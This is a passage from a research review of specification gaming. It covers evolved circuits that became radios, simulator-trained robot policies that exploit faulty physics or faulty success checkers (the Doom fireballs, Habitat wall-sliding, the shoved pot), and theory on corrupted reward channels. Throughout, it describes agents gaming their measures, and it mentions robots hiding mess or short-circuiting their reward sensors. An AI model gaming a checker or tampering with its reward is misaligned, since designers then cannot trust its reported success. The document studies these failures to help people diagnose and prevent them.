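A longer test would penalise signals that wander, including those the oscilloscope showed, but a radio tuned to a steady 25 kHz signal could pass a test of any length. Requiring 100 millivolts would exclude the radios that Layzell found, but evolution might then produce a stronger amplifier. Imposing this requirement from the start would also remove the reward for weak noise that got evolution started. Layzell could have introduced it once some circuits had begun to oscillate.

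These repairs don't check whether a circuit generates its own signal, as an oscillator does, or picks one up from outside, as a radio does. Each circuit could be tested twice, once in its normal surroundings and once with outside signals blocked. An oscillator would give the same output both times, while a radio would give no output in the second test. Shielding would then be part of the measure rather than a permanent change to the environment.

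Dharna and colleagues class the radio as an exploit of the environment, a group in which they say the objective may accurately represent what the designers wanted. Layzell's score doesn't fit that description, because it rewarded noise. By the replacement test, the radio is a measurement exploit if the circuit was meant to work in that laboratory. The physics there was already real, so S − R is zero and the whole gap is R − V. But if the circuit was meant for a room without computers, it would lose its score when moved there, and the gap would fall under S − R. In the sum, a move from one real room to another counts the same as a move from a simulator to reality.

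### Real but local

Thompson's circuit performed its task, but reliably only under conditions like those in which it had evolved, whereas the radio failed at its task even in its own laboratory. Lehman and colleagues therefore list Thompson's circuit among unexpected but valid solutions, not among bugs or badly specified scores. That is fair if the task was to distinguish two tones on that chip. But a manufacturer who wanted to load the same design onto thousands of chips would say that the tests had covered too few conditions.

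Some of Layzell's real oscillators depended just as much on their particular parts and surroundings. When Layzell swapped transistors for others of the same type, the frequency changed by as much as 30 percent. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current leaked to ground through it. Other circuits stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Once the computer had reloaded them, they worked with the iron on or off, so they didn't need it. But they failed if the computer set the switches in a different order, which suggests that they relied on an electrical charge left behind during loading.

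Layzell's oscillators worked in reality but failed in a simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected. This was the opposite of the error with Sims's swimmers, which moved impossibly fast in a simulator because its physics was wrong. The circuit that needed an oscilloscope worked in simulation once the researchers represented the oscilloscope as a resistor. A simulator can therefore reproduce such an effect, but only after someone has discovered it.

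Newer chips show the same dependence. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved a circuit to produce a set number of pulses per second, then loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third ran at a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz. By contrast, a simple oscillator they designed by hand ran on all four chips they tried, with frequencies that differed by only about 6 percent. The evolved circuit was also sensitive to temperature. On the original chip, heating to 62°C raised its frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, and the circuit recovered when it cooled. After refrigeration at 7°C, it took several minutes to start working. These results come from a single evolved circuit, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

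The evolved circuit also slightly exploited how its success was measured. The score counted pulses over one second regardless of their spacing, and the circuit's pulses came at irregular intervals. In later readings, the count could miss the target by as much as 100.

| Circuit | Where it evolved | Under other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's tone circuit | Did the task perfectly | Small errors when hotter or colder; lost 7 percent of its score in another corner of the chip |
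| Layzell's real oscillators | Did the task within 1 percent | Frequency changed by up to 30 percent with new transistors |
| Layzell's radios | Scored highly without oscillating stably | Would have no signal to amplify away from computers |
| Whitley and colleagues' pulse circuit | Roughly the right number of pulses, unevenly spaced | No output on two of three other chips |

Circuits evolved in real hardware can exploit a designer's mistaken assumptions about physics, but not errors in the physics itself. Thompson's result contradicted the assumption that unconnected cells don't affect each other, and Layzell's contradicted the assumption that a signal at the output must come from the circuit. Krakovna and colleagues make a related argument about mistaken assumptions in general. An exploit of real physics works wherever the physical effect behind it is present. A quirk of one piece of silicon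 may exist nowhere else, but most offices have computers that emit radio signals, and almost every building has mains hum. The extreme case is an error in simulated physics, whose effect exists only inside the simulator.

Some exploits of the environment begin in reality, so the common view that they all disappear there is too simple. How far an exploit spreads depends on how common the exploited effect is.

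Thompson proposed making evolved circuits less dependent on a particular chip and its conditions by testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A design could then score well only if it worked on all of them. The chips could run in parallel, so this would not slow evolution down. According to Whitley and colleagues, Thompson later built such a test system and called it the Evolvatron. However, a circuit that must work on every chip can't exploit a useful quirk found in only one. Bird and Layzell warn that constraining evolution to get more understandable circuits also gives up some of the benefits of unconventional designs.

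Varied testing would catch some radios too, but only if the signals around the boards varied between tests. Ten boards in ten rooms would each need a computer nearby to set the switches and record the score. If those computers all emitted similar signals, a radio could pass in every room.

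## Simulator-trained robot policies tested outside their simulator

A policy that exploits false physics should lose its score as soon as it leaves the simulator, unlike Layzell's evolved radios, which amplified real signals. A few experiments have tested this by running policies outside the simulators they were trained in, though two of them used a video game or a second simulator rather than a physical robot.

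### Doom: monsters that never fired

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room in the video game Doom, without letting it play the game during training. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

The agent practised in a learned simulator, built from recordings of 10,000 games played with random moves. One neural network compressed each picture into 64 numbers. Another predicted the next 64 numbers, and whether the agent would die, from the current 64 numbers, the agent's action and the network's own *hidden state*, numbers that serve as its memory of the game so far. Artificial evolution then trained a policy with only 1,088 adjustable numbers entirely on these predictions.

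In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some runs. If a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made the fireball disappear. The agent's movement has no such effect in the real game.

The policy could read the hidden state, which made the exploit easy to find. In the learned simulator, a fireball is only a pattern in the network's numbers, so the numbers that lead to one may reach the policy before any fireball is visible. Every action changes these numbers, and the policy only has to learn which actions push them away from that pattern. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory. But hiding the state would also have deprived the agent of useful information. In a car-racing game, a policy of the same design averaged 906 points with the hidden state and 632 without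 it.

Ha and Schmidhuber instead made the simulator more random. Their network assigns probabilities to several possible futures, and the program draws one. A setting called *temperature* controls the draw. In its usual form, it raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a monster has a 10 percent chance of firing at temperature 1, that chance is about 1.2 percent at 0.5, less than one in a billion at 0.1, and about 16 percent at 1.3.

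| Temperature | Score in the learned simulator (S) | Score in the actual game (R) | S − R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

A random agent survives about 210 steps in the game. The policies trained at the two lowest temperatures scored almost perfectly in the simulator but did no better than random in the game. Choosing a temperature by simulator score would have selected the policy with the lowest game score in the table.

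Some of this false score required no clever exploitation, because at temperature 0.1 the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Even a policy that stood still would have survived. At temperature 1.15, the simulator was harder than the game, and the policy did better in the game than in the simulator.

Robots that train on generated video face a similar problem. *WoVR* (2026) shows a learned simulator predicting a successful grasp when the same attempt fails in reality. This differs from the simulated hand that hovered in front of a camera in 2017, which wasn't holding anything even in its own simulator but looked to the people judging it as if it were.

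### ANYmal D: a simulator that had never seen a fall

ANYmal D is a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained policies for it in a learned simulator built only from recorded motion, and report that a walking policy worked on the physical robot. Their simulator makes five predictions of each next state. Where the five disagree, it has probably seen too little data, so the training reward includes a penalty:

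training reward = task reward − λ × disagreement

With λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the simulator but often collided with things or failed to walk when tested on what Li and colleagues call "real dynamics". With λ at 2 or above, the policies were too cautious.

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the simulator from the released code and the only released recording, 10,000 rows covering 200 seconds of walking. A pilot study compared policies trained in the original simulator with policies trained in three rebuilt ones.

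| Simulator used for training | Reward in that simulator | Test episodes that ended in a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Released by the original team | 2.07 | 10% |
| Three rebuilt versions | 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 | 100% |

The rewards aren't strictly comparable, because the rebuilt versions made only one prediction at a time and so had no disagreement penalty. Even so, the rebuilt versions predicted a fall in at most 0.2 percent of 512 simulated episodes, or about one episode, while the same policies fell in all 80 test episodes.

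Singh writes that the policies fell "in physics", meaning in a model of the ANYmal robot that Singh built by hand in the MuJoCo physics engine, not on a physical robot. The model is a reasonable stand-in, since the original team's own walking policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there. The test shows that the false scores did not carry over to a second, independently built simulator. The policies would very probably fall on the real robot too, but nobody has tried them on it.

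This happened because none of the recording's 10,000 rows shows a fall, so the part of the simulator that predicts the end of an episode had no examples to learn from. Even when Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true history of a robot about to fall, they predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12 percent of cases. Training also pushed the policies into unfamiliar motion, with simulated states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the original team's policy. The simulated robot could move in ways that would topple a real one and still collect reward.

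By the replacement test, this is a dynamics exploit, because the score disappears under physics in which the robot can fall. As with Feldt's aircraft brake, the fault would be in the measure instead if engineers used the same fall predictor to score a physical robot.

Singh also trained simulators on 6 million time steps generated in MuJoCo, including motion from earlier failed policies, and this time kept the disagreement penalty. In the simulator trained on all of this data, episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1 as training went on. The penalty outweighed anything the policy could earn by walking, so the policy learned to end each episode immediately. The penalty was meant to prevent the policy from exploiting errors in the simulated dynamics, but it led the policy to exploit the reward instead. Singh attributes part of the problem to design mistakes, including training the simulators too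 little.

### Sliding along walls

The clearest hardware evidence comes from a wheeled robot. In Habitat, an indoor navigation simulator, an agent that hits a wall slides along it by default, whereas a real robot stops. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found that trained policies used the sliding to cut corners, sometimes covering less distance than the shortest route a solid robot could take.

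To test how well success in simulation predicts success in reality, researchers scanned a laboratory room in three dimensions and loaded the scan into the Habitat simulator. They ran nine navigation policies both there and in the real room on a LoCoBot, a small research robot. The correlation between simulated and real success, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship, was 0.18 with the settings from a 2019 navigation contest and 0.844 after a few changes to the simulator. On a score that also rewards short routes, 9 of the 36 pairs of policies swapped order between simulation and reality before the changes, and 5 did afterwards.

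Kadian and colleagues attribute the original mismatch largely to sliding. The mechanism is clear, because a robot that stops at a wall can't gain distance by sliding along it. But they chose the new settings to maximise the correlation, so 0.844 probably overstates how well the repaired simulator predicts real performance, and nine policies is a small sample.

Driving into walls can also damage a real robot, so Kadian and colleagues limited each run to 40 collisions.

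*What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) reports that most researchers now switch sliding off, but Habitat still enables it by default, and at least one public system, FGPrompt, trains and tests with it on. Exploiting sliding can therefore still raise published simulator scores, even though the exploit fails on a robot.

### The Open Ant: jittering feet

*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small four-legged robot that costs about $2,200 in parts and comes with a matching MuJoCo simulation. In early experiments, some policies learned to jitter the robot's feet very quickly. This moved the simulated robot forward and earned a high reward, but the physical robot could not reproduce the motion.

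The simulated contact between foot and floor was faulty. Lupu and colleagues changed two settings that control how soft and how damped this contact is. They then sent the simulated robot rapid motor commands to check that it no longer slid across the floor. This check takes little effort and doesn't require a trained policy. They also made the simulated motors respond more slowly, because the original ones could produce jerky motion.

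The case shows that this kind of exploit can fail on hardware, but how much reward it lost is unknown because Lupu and colleagues give no scores for the jittering policies.

In a later comparison, they trained 2,304 policies in simulation and picked ten (though the paper numbers them 1 to 11) whose simulated speeds ranged evenly from 13 to 23 centimetres per second. Each then controlled the physical robot for ten minutes without further training. All walked in the right direction with some success, but the best policy in simulation came sixth on the robot.

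A policy can drop in the ranking without a dramatic exploit. The fastest of 2,304 policies is likely to be one whose speed the simulator overestimates, for the reason Muratore and colleagues gave in their account of simulation optimisation bias. Chance could also explain some of the reshuffling, since each policy had only one ten-minute test and some got tangled in the robot's cable more than others.

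### Learning on the robot brings in a physical measure

The Open Ant can also learn without a simulator. In five 80-minute trials, the robot used one simple learning method from scratch and reached 2 to 4 centimetres per second within about an hour. A policy trained this way can't exploit faulty simulated physics, because it learns from the robot's real motion.

But the reward now depends on equipment. An overhead webcam tracks one printed marker on the robot's body and another on the ground. At each step the program calculates

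reward = (new position − old position) · target direction

The dot product counts only movement along the target direction and subtracts movement the other way. As long as the direction stays the same, the rewards add up to the net distance between start and finish, so a robot that rocks back and forth earns nothing. The rule is fairly robust, but it still rewards any movement of the marker that the camera reports, whether the robot walks, drags itself or is pulled by its cable. Lupu and colleagues list worn feet, floor dust and tangled cables among their practical problems, but they list no exploit of the webcam, which a policy would have little time to find in an hour of learning.

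Kadian and colleagues also had to measure success differently outside the simulator. Their robot succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal, and in simulation its position was known exactly. On the real robot, a LoCoBot, position estimates from the wheels and motion sensors were off by about 40 centimetres on average. The team added a laser scanner, which reduced the error to about 7 centimetres. With the original sensors, the program could have recorded a success when the robot had stopped well short of its goal.

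### Why the usual remedies leave a faulty measure alone

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) divides remedies for the gap between simulation and reality into those that make the simulator more realistic and those that prepare the policy for whatever errors remain.

Engineers make a simulator more realistic mainly by calibrating it, which means measuring the real robot's friction, mass and delays and copying them into the simulator. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites an assembly task in which policies succeeded in half of the real attempts when the simulator modelled noise and the timing of movements, and in none when it didn't.

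Matching recorded motion more closely is not always enough, however. Singh adjusted the released ANYmal simulator with data from the MuJoCo model, producing 18 altered copies. All 18 predicted that model's motion better than the original simulator did, one and eight steps ahead. Yet policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. Singh doesn't know why, but points out that recorded motion from a good policy contains no information about the strange states that a policy visits during training. A better guide was whether a policy already known to walk still walked when run in each simulator.

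*Domain randomisation*, the best-known way to prepare a policy for the remaining errors, varies the simulator's friction, masses, delays and other properties during training. It works against dynamics exploits but not against measurement exploits. Suppose, for example, that training covers ten levels of friction, and one policy's trick works at only three of them.

| Invented policy | Score where the trick works | Average over ten levels of friction |
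|---|---|---|
| Honest walker | 6 | 6 |
| Dynamics exploit that needs low friction | 10 | 3 |
| Measurement exploit | 10 | 10 |

When friction is fixed at a low level, both exploits score higher than the walker that uses neither. When friction varies, the dynamics exploit scores lowest, but the measurement exploit still scores highest because the faulty measure gives it full credit at every friction level. Randomisation also fails against a dynamics exploit if it varies a property the exploit doesn't depend on. For example, a policy that slides along walls because of a rule in Habitat's code could keep sliding at any level of friction.

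The usual definition of successful transfer also leaves out the true value V. Aljalbout and colleagues define the "performance gap" as the difference between a policy's scores in simulation and in reality under the same reward function, which is the size of S − R in the earlier sum. By this definition, the wrong-drawer failures that Luo and colleagues found would count as excellent transfer, because they were about as common on the real arm as in simulation.

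In Singh's audit, two badly damaged copies of the ANYmal simulator produced policies that stood still. When Singh tested them in MuJoCo, they never fell, and the ordinary training reward ranked their simulators third and fourth out of nine, although the robot had ignored every command to walk. Testing them with more accurate physics did not reveal the problem, because a real robot can also stand still. Singh had to write a new score based on how closely the robot followed its commands. Standing still scored 0.069, and the original team's policy scored 0.942.

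Some remedies do change the reward. Aljalbout and colleagues mention penalties for large or abrupt actions, which would probably have discouraged the Open Ant's jitter. Such a penalty reduces the reward for unrealistic motion, but it doesn't check whether the robot has done its task. Randomising a camera's position could also have exposed the hand that only appeared to grasp, but only because that camera was part of how success was measured. Dharna and colleagues say that fixing a flawed reward usually involves changing what the agent is rewarded for.

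Testing a policy on a real robot can reveal a bad measure of success if someone judges the result without relying on that measure. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend a recipe that ends with testing the policy in reality, adjusting the simulator to match, and training again. If engineers score the real test with the same faulty measure, they will find nothing to adjust.

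## The shoved pot: one exploit with both faults, tried on a real robot

In one simulated task, robot policies earned false credit because both the measure of success and the physics were faulty. *Prism-GRPO* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the case and reports the results of running the policies on a real arm.

The task, Move Can Pot, comes from *RoboTwin 2.0* (2025), a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. The robot's instruction is to lift a can and place it beside a pot. Some policies learned to hit the pot so that it slid towards the can. The success checker gave them full credit, although the can had not moved.

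### How a can passed without moving

According to *ACiT* (2026), a robot control paper that uses the same benchmark, the checker requires the can to lie beside the pot, within tolerances of 20 centimetres, 3.5 centimetres and 15 degrees. The can must also be at table height, and both grippers must be open.

If the robot never touches the can or closes its gripper, the can is already at table height and the gripper is already open. The can's orientation also matters. Deng and colleagues say the can must be upright, while *ACiT* says it must be on its side. Since stationary cans passed, their starting orientation must have been acceptable. That leaves only the can's position relative to the pot, which the robot can change by moving either object.

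The shove began when the policy used the wrong arm. The left arm is supposed to handle cans to the left of the pot, and the right arm cans to the right. In some scenes with the can on the left, the policy used the right arm's pickup motion, and the arm hit the pot in its way. In simulation, the hit could send the pot unrealistically far, so that it ended up beside the can.

Deng and colleagues don't identify the error in the simulated contact. It may be related to an error Zhou and colleagues found in RoboTwin's physics engine, which threw a can a median of 1.55 metres out of a thin-walled basket. A pot also has thin walls, but wrong values for its mass or friction could explain the long slide too.

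These shoves needed both faults to succeed. With realistic contact, the pot would have stopped short of the can. A checker that tracked the pot would have rejected the result no matter how far the pot slid.

Pushing can also be a legitimate solution. *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), which introduced the training recipe that Deng and colleagues build on, reports that a policy learned to push the can to the pot, although every demonstration had shown the robot grasping it. The researchers welcomed this as an efficient shortcut and named it "pushcut". As they describe the task, the can only has to end up next to the pot, which pushing achieves. Training raised the success rate from 28.1 to 61.2 percent, but the checker couldn't distinguish a pushed can from a shoved pot, so the successes after training may include both.

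### Three training methods

Deng and colleagues compared three main methods, each starting from the same policy, trained on demonstrations. In *Binary GRPO*, the robot attempts each scene eight times. A success earns 1 and a failure 0, and training makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. If all eight score the same, none is better than average, so the program discards them.

*RL-ZVP* uses those groups. When all eight attempts succeed, it reinforces every one of them regardless of how the robot succeeded, and most strongly at the steps where the policy was least certain.

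*Prism-GRPO*, the method Deng and colleagues propose, adds a bonus of up to 0.2 for clean movement. The robot gets the full bonus if it touches nothing but the can. Otherwise, the bonus shrinks as the impulse of its hardest contact with anything else increases, reaching zero at 6 newton-seconds.

They trained five policies with each method and counted a shove whenever an attempt succeeded and the pot had moved at least 10 centimetres.

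| Method | Lowest shove rate in five runs | Highest shove rate in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| RL-ZVP | 0.6% | 20.0% |
| Binary GRPO | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Prism-GRPO | 0.6% | 1.3% |

Even RL-ZVP produced one policy that hardly ever shoved, so chance events during training matter a great deal.

Prism-GRPO's reward formula discourages shoving. Suppose seven of the eight attempts are clean placements and one is a hard shove. Under Binary GRPO, all eight earn 1, and the program discards the group. Under Prism-GRPO, the clean placements earn 1.2 and the shove earns 1.0. The method compares each attempt with the average of the other seven, so the shove scores −0.2 and becomes less likely, while each clean placement scores about +0.03.

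But if the other seven attempts are clean failures, they earn 0.2 each and the shove scores +0.8, so Prism-GRPO strongly reinforces the shove. The checker is still flawed, and the bonus discourages shoving only in scenes where the policy sometimes succeeds by other means. The bonus also depends on the hardest contact, not on how far the pot moves, so a slow, gentle push might lose very little of it.

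The bonus uses the simulator's record of forces, so training on a physical robot would require another way to detect contact. Deng and colleagues tried replacing that record with a model that judged whether contact occurred from eight video frames of each attempt at another task, lifting a pot. The model missed the contact in 48 of the 108 attempts where it occurred.

### Twenty-five trials on a real arm

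Deng and colleagues then ran one policy from each method on a Piper robot arm, without further training.

| Policy | Shoves | Clean successes | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ZVP | 5 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
| Binary GRPO | 1 of 25 | 4 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Prism-GRPO | 0 of 25 | 6 of 25 | 19 of 25 |

They designed the trials to provoke shoving. For each method, they considered the policies that succeeded in about 65 percent of simulated attempts and chose the one that shoved the pot most often in simulation. They also placed the can to the left of the pot in every trial, because the shoves arise when it is there.

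RL-ZVP's real rate of 20 percent equals its highest simulated rate, but shoves were counted differently in the two settings. The paper's appendix defines a shove on the real robot as an attempt to move the pot towards the stationary can. It sets no minimum distance and doesn't require the can to end up beside the pot. A blow that moved the pot 2 centimetres could therefore count as a shove on the real robot but not in the simulator.

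The position of the can also affects the comparison. If half the simulated scenes have the can on the left, and shoves happen only in those scenes, an overall rate of 20 percent means shoves happen in 40 percent of the left-hand scenes. The real trials used only left-hand scenes, so a 20 percent rate in those trials could be a decrease from simulation.

### What carried over and what didn't

The learned motion carried over to the real arm, which swung at the pot in a fifth of the RL-ZVP policy's trials. The physical Open Ant, by contrast, couldn't reproduce the jitter that had worked in simulation.

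Deng and colleagues report that the real pot moved much less than the simulated one and that such shoves often failed, but they don't say how many of the five left the can beside the pot. Without that number, nobody can say how much of the false credit in the earlier sum came from the physics and how much from the measure.

The checker's flaw would also occur on any workbench where a program compares only the final positions of the can and the pot. This is an inference from the checker's rule, since Deng and colleagues report no test of the original checker on the real robot. Their results list shoves separately from clean successes, a distinction that checker could not have made.

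It is also unclear how much of the lost displacement was due to faulty simulated physics. Deng and colleagues attribute the loss both to real contact behaving differently from simulated contact and to the limit they put on the arm's speed for safety. No joint could turn more than 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) in one control step. If the policy's command exceeded this limit, the program scaled down the whole arm's movement.

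A speed limit can make a large difference, because the distance an object slides after a blow grows with the square of its starting speed:

distance = v² / (2μg)

Here v is the speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity. With μ = 0.3, a pot that starts at 1 metre per second slides about 17 centimetres, and one that starts at half that speed slides about 4 centimetres. The safety limit might therefore have made the shoves fail even if the simulator had modelled contact perfectly. Running the simulated policies under the same limit would show how much the limit matters.

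A steady push doesn't depend on sliding, because the pot goes as far as the arm pushes it. A real robot could push a pot to a can this way, and the flawed checker would accept the result.

### How strong the evidence is

The RL-ZVP policy's five shoves in 25 trials give a 95 percent interval of about 7 to 41 percent for its true rate. Prism-GRPO's zero in 25 is compatible with a rate as high as 14 percent. If these two policies were equally likely to shove, all five shoves would come from the same policy about 5 percent of the time. For RL-ZVP and Binary GRPO, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 19 percent of the time. The difference between RL-ZVP and Prism-GRPO is therefore probably real, but the difference between RL-ZVP and Binary GRPO could easily be chance. Deng and colleagues caution against reading much into the difference between six clean successes and four.

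These intervals apply to three particular policies, not to the methods that produced them. The simulated runs varied so much that another RL-ZVP policy might never have shoved the pot.

The robots also differed. The simulated one had two arms, but the commands Deng and colleagues describe for the real one cover six joints and a gripper, which is enough for a single arm. They don't say which arm it was. If the real robot had only a right arm, it couldn't have made the left-arm placement the task requires when the can is on the left.

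The study covers one task, and another RoboTwin task suggests that a policy trained with a flawed checker can still work. In Click Bell, the robot has to press a bell. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the simulator can report contact across an air gap of up to 2 centimetres and that the checker accepts this as a press. Correcting the checker lowered one policy's success rate from 95 to 20 percent, while another policy kept all its successes. Yet *SimpleVLA-RL* reports that reinforcement learning in simulation raised success at Click Bell on real arms from 30 to 60 percent. Some policies evidently learn to press the bell even though the checker would also accept hovering just above it.

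Deng and colleagues set out to compare training methods, not faults. All their policies trained with the same contact physics and the same checker, so comparing the policies can't show what either fault contributed.

### An experiment that would separate the faults

To separate them, researchers could repair the contact model alone, the checker alone, and then both, and compare the results with the original simulator.

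| | Original checker | Checker that tracks the pot |
|---|---|---|
| Original contact | Hard blows can earn credit | Moving the pot earns nothing |
| Repaired contact | Hard blows fall short, but steady pushes could earn credit | Moving the pot earns nothing |

To fix the simulated contact, they could strike and push a real pot at several speeds, measure how far it moves, and adjust the simulator until the simulated pot moves as far. All four versions should include the real arm's speed limit, so that its effects aren't confused with those of the contact error.

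The new checker could require the pot to finish within, say, 2 centimetres of where it started. If the designers don't accept pushing, it could also require the robot to lift the can. But checkers can also be too strict. Song and colleagues found 31 flaws in RoboTwin 2.0's checkers, of which 20 gave credit for unfinished tasks and 11 withheld it for finished ones. They tested their repaired checkers, for RoboTwin and two other benchmarks, on 1,233 successful scripted demonstrations to make sure the repairs hadn't made any task harder. The new checker could easily be tested the same way, because RoboTwin's scripted program completes Move Can Pot in 96 percent of attempts with a simulated Piper.

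Researchers have made each kind of repair separately. Song and colleagues kept the physics unchanged and scored the same attempts with the original and repaired checkers. The repaired checkers changed between 3.1 and 5.6 percent of the verdicts for five RoboTwin policies. Zhou and colleagues reran policies in a repaired physics engine. Both groups tested policies that were already trained, which would be a quick first step for the shoved pot too. But if the existing shoves need both faults, either repair alone will eliminate them, and each fault will seem to explain the whole problem.

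Retraining would be more informative, because a policy that no longer benefits from a hard blow might learn a steady push instead. Five training runs with RL-ZVP, the method most prone to shoving, in each of the four versions would make 20 runs. Each run took Deng and colleagues 12 to 16 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors, so all 20 would take 240 to 320 hours on one such machine.

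The resulting policies would then run on the real robot, with the can on either side of the pot. A camera should measure how far the pot moves, and both checkers should score every trial. Someone who doesn't know which policy is running should judge whether the robot did the task.

If the common view is right, policies trained with repaired contact and the original checker will still move the pot on the real robot. They may even do it more successfully than Deng and colleagues' policies, because they practised on a pot that slides realistically. Policies trained with the original contact and the new checker should rarely do it. If repairing the contact is enough to stop the behaviour, the policy could exploit the checker's flaw only because of the bad physics, and the common view would not describe this case well.

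Twenty-five trials per version would be too few. The researchers would need about 75 per version, or 300 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the shove rate from 20 to 5 percent. They would probably need more, spread across all 20 policies, because policies from the same method can differ so much.

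## Why measurement faults are expected to carry over, and the objections

The shoved pot is unusual because the exploit needed both kinds of fault. The table below lists the exploits described so far, starting with faulty physics, then mixed or disputed cases, then faulty measures. The fourth column shows whether the designers wanted the agent to work only in a simulation or game. The table leaves out faults that no agent exploited, such as the cans that a physics engine threw out of baskets.

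| Case | Fault in the physics | Fault in the measure | Target a simulation or game | Outside the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's twitching swimmers and self-striking jumpers | Yes | No | Yes | Would lose their free energy |
| Cheney's vibrating soft robots | Yes | No | Yes | Would lose their free energy |
| Hide-and-seek agents surfing on boxes | Yes | No | Yes | Could not move a real box this way |
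| Doom agent that made fireballs vanish | Yes | No | Yes | Had no such power in the actual game |
| Habitat robots sliding along walls | Yes | No | No | Real robots stop at walls |
| Open Ant's jittering feet | Yes | No | No | The real robot could not reproduce the motion |
| ANYmal D policies trained without recorded falls | Yes | No | No | Fell in every test in a second simulator |
| Walker sliding on interlocked legs | Yes | Arguably | Yes | Would lose its slide |
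| NERO robots climbing walls | Depends on the intended game | No | Yes | Worked until the developers removed the bug |
| Feldt's aircraft brake | Yes | Possibly | No | Could break a real cable |
| Punch's carbon molecules | Yes | Same formula | No | Would have enormous energy |
| ANYmal D policies that stood still | Yes | Yes | No | Stood still in a second simulator too |
| Shoved pot | Yes | Yes | No | The real arm hit the pot, which moved much less |
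| Sims's falling columns, Krcah's towers and poles | No | Yes | Yes | Would score in reality too |
| Hiders that ran away with a box | No | Yes | Yes | Would stay hidden in reality too |
| CoastRunners boat | No | Yes | Yes | Would circle wherever targets reappear and earn points |
| Q\*bert's endless level | No | Depends on the goal | Yes | Works on the Atari version, perhaps not in the arcade |
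| StarCraft II, NetHack and Minecraft agents | No | Yes | Yes | Worked in the games themselves |
| Flipped Lego block | No | Yes | Yes | Would work with a real block |
| Hand hovering in front of an object | No | Yes | Yes | Would look the same to a single real camera |
| Robots that opened the wrong drawer | No | Yes | No | Carried over to a real arm |
| Lens 20 metres thick | No | Yes | No | Would be just as thick |
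| Roomba driving backwards | No simulator | Yes | No | Happened in reality, according to one tweet |
| Eurisko, GenProg and language-model agents | No simulator | Yes | No | Happened in working software |
| Layzell's radios | No simulator | Yes | No | Real, but needed computers nearby |
| Thompson's and Whitley's circuits | No simulator | Too few conditions tested | No | Real, but unreliable on other chips |

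Researchers ran behaviour learned in a simulator on a physical robot in only four of these cases. The Habitat robots' sliding and the Open Ant's jitter failed on the physical robots. Wrong-drawer openings still occurred, and the real arm still hit the pot but moved it much less. These results agree with the common view, but most other entries in the last column are either predictions or cases that never involved a simulator. The common view therefore depends heavily on a general argument about how people measure success in the real world.

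### Sensors, records and people

In simulation, a program can read from memory whether a drawer is open. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) argues that an agent in the real world can confirm such things only through "imperfect perceptions". Its example is an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess. The robot could clean the office, but it could also earn the reward by closing its eyes, covering the mess, or hiding from people who might point out more mess, none of which depends on faulty physics.

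The measure is also part of the world the agent acts in. A capable agent could alter whatever computes its reward, such as a sensor or a set of transistors. If a person supplies the reward, the agent could influence that person. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that earns reward for satisfying its users. It could do this by giving good directions or by nudging users towards destinations that are easier to reach.

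This argument shows that opportunities exist, but it doesn't show that agents will take them. Amodei and colleagues also note that designers could, in principle, always write a reward equivalent to the true objective in terms of actions and observations. In practice, such a reward is often too complicated to use, and writing it requires knowing exactly how the observations relate to the world, which designers often don't know.

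### Two worlds with the same readings

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied what an agent can learn without that knowledge. Let R(s) be the true reward in state s, between 0 and 1. A function C, which can differ from state to state, turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

observed reward in s = C_s(R(s))

C changes nothing where the sensor works. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

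Suppose the robot can stay in the kitchen, where the sensor reads 0, or in the shower, where it reads 1. Both readings are correct in world A, but both are wrong in world B, where the kitchen is worth 1 and the shower 0.

| What the robot does | True reward per step in world A | True reward per step in world B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the shower | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stays in the kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
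| Tosses a coin at each step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The robot can't find out which world it is in, because it gets the same readings in both.

The general proof works the same way. It pairs every possible world with one in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption undoes the change, so an agent observes the same rewards in both. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step. Averaged over the pair, every agent, including one that acts at random, earns a true reward of 1/2 per step.

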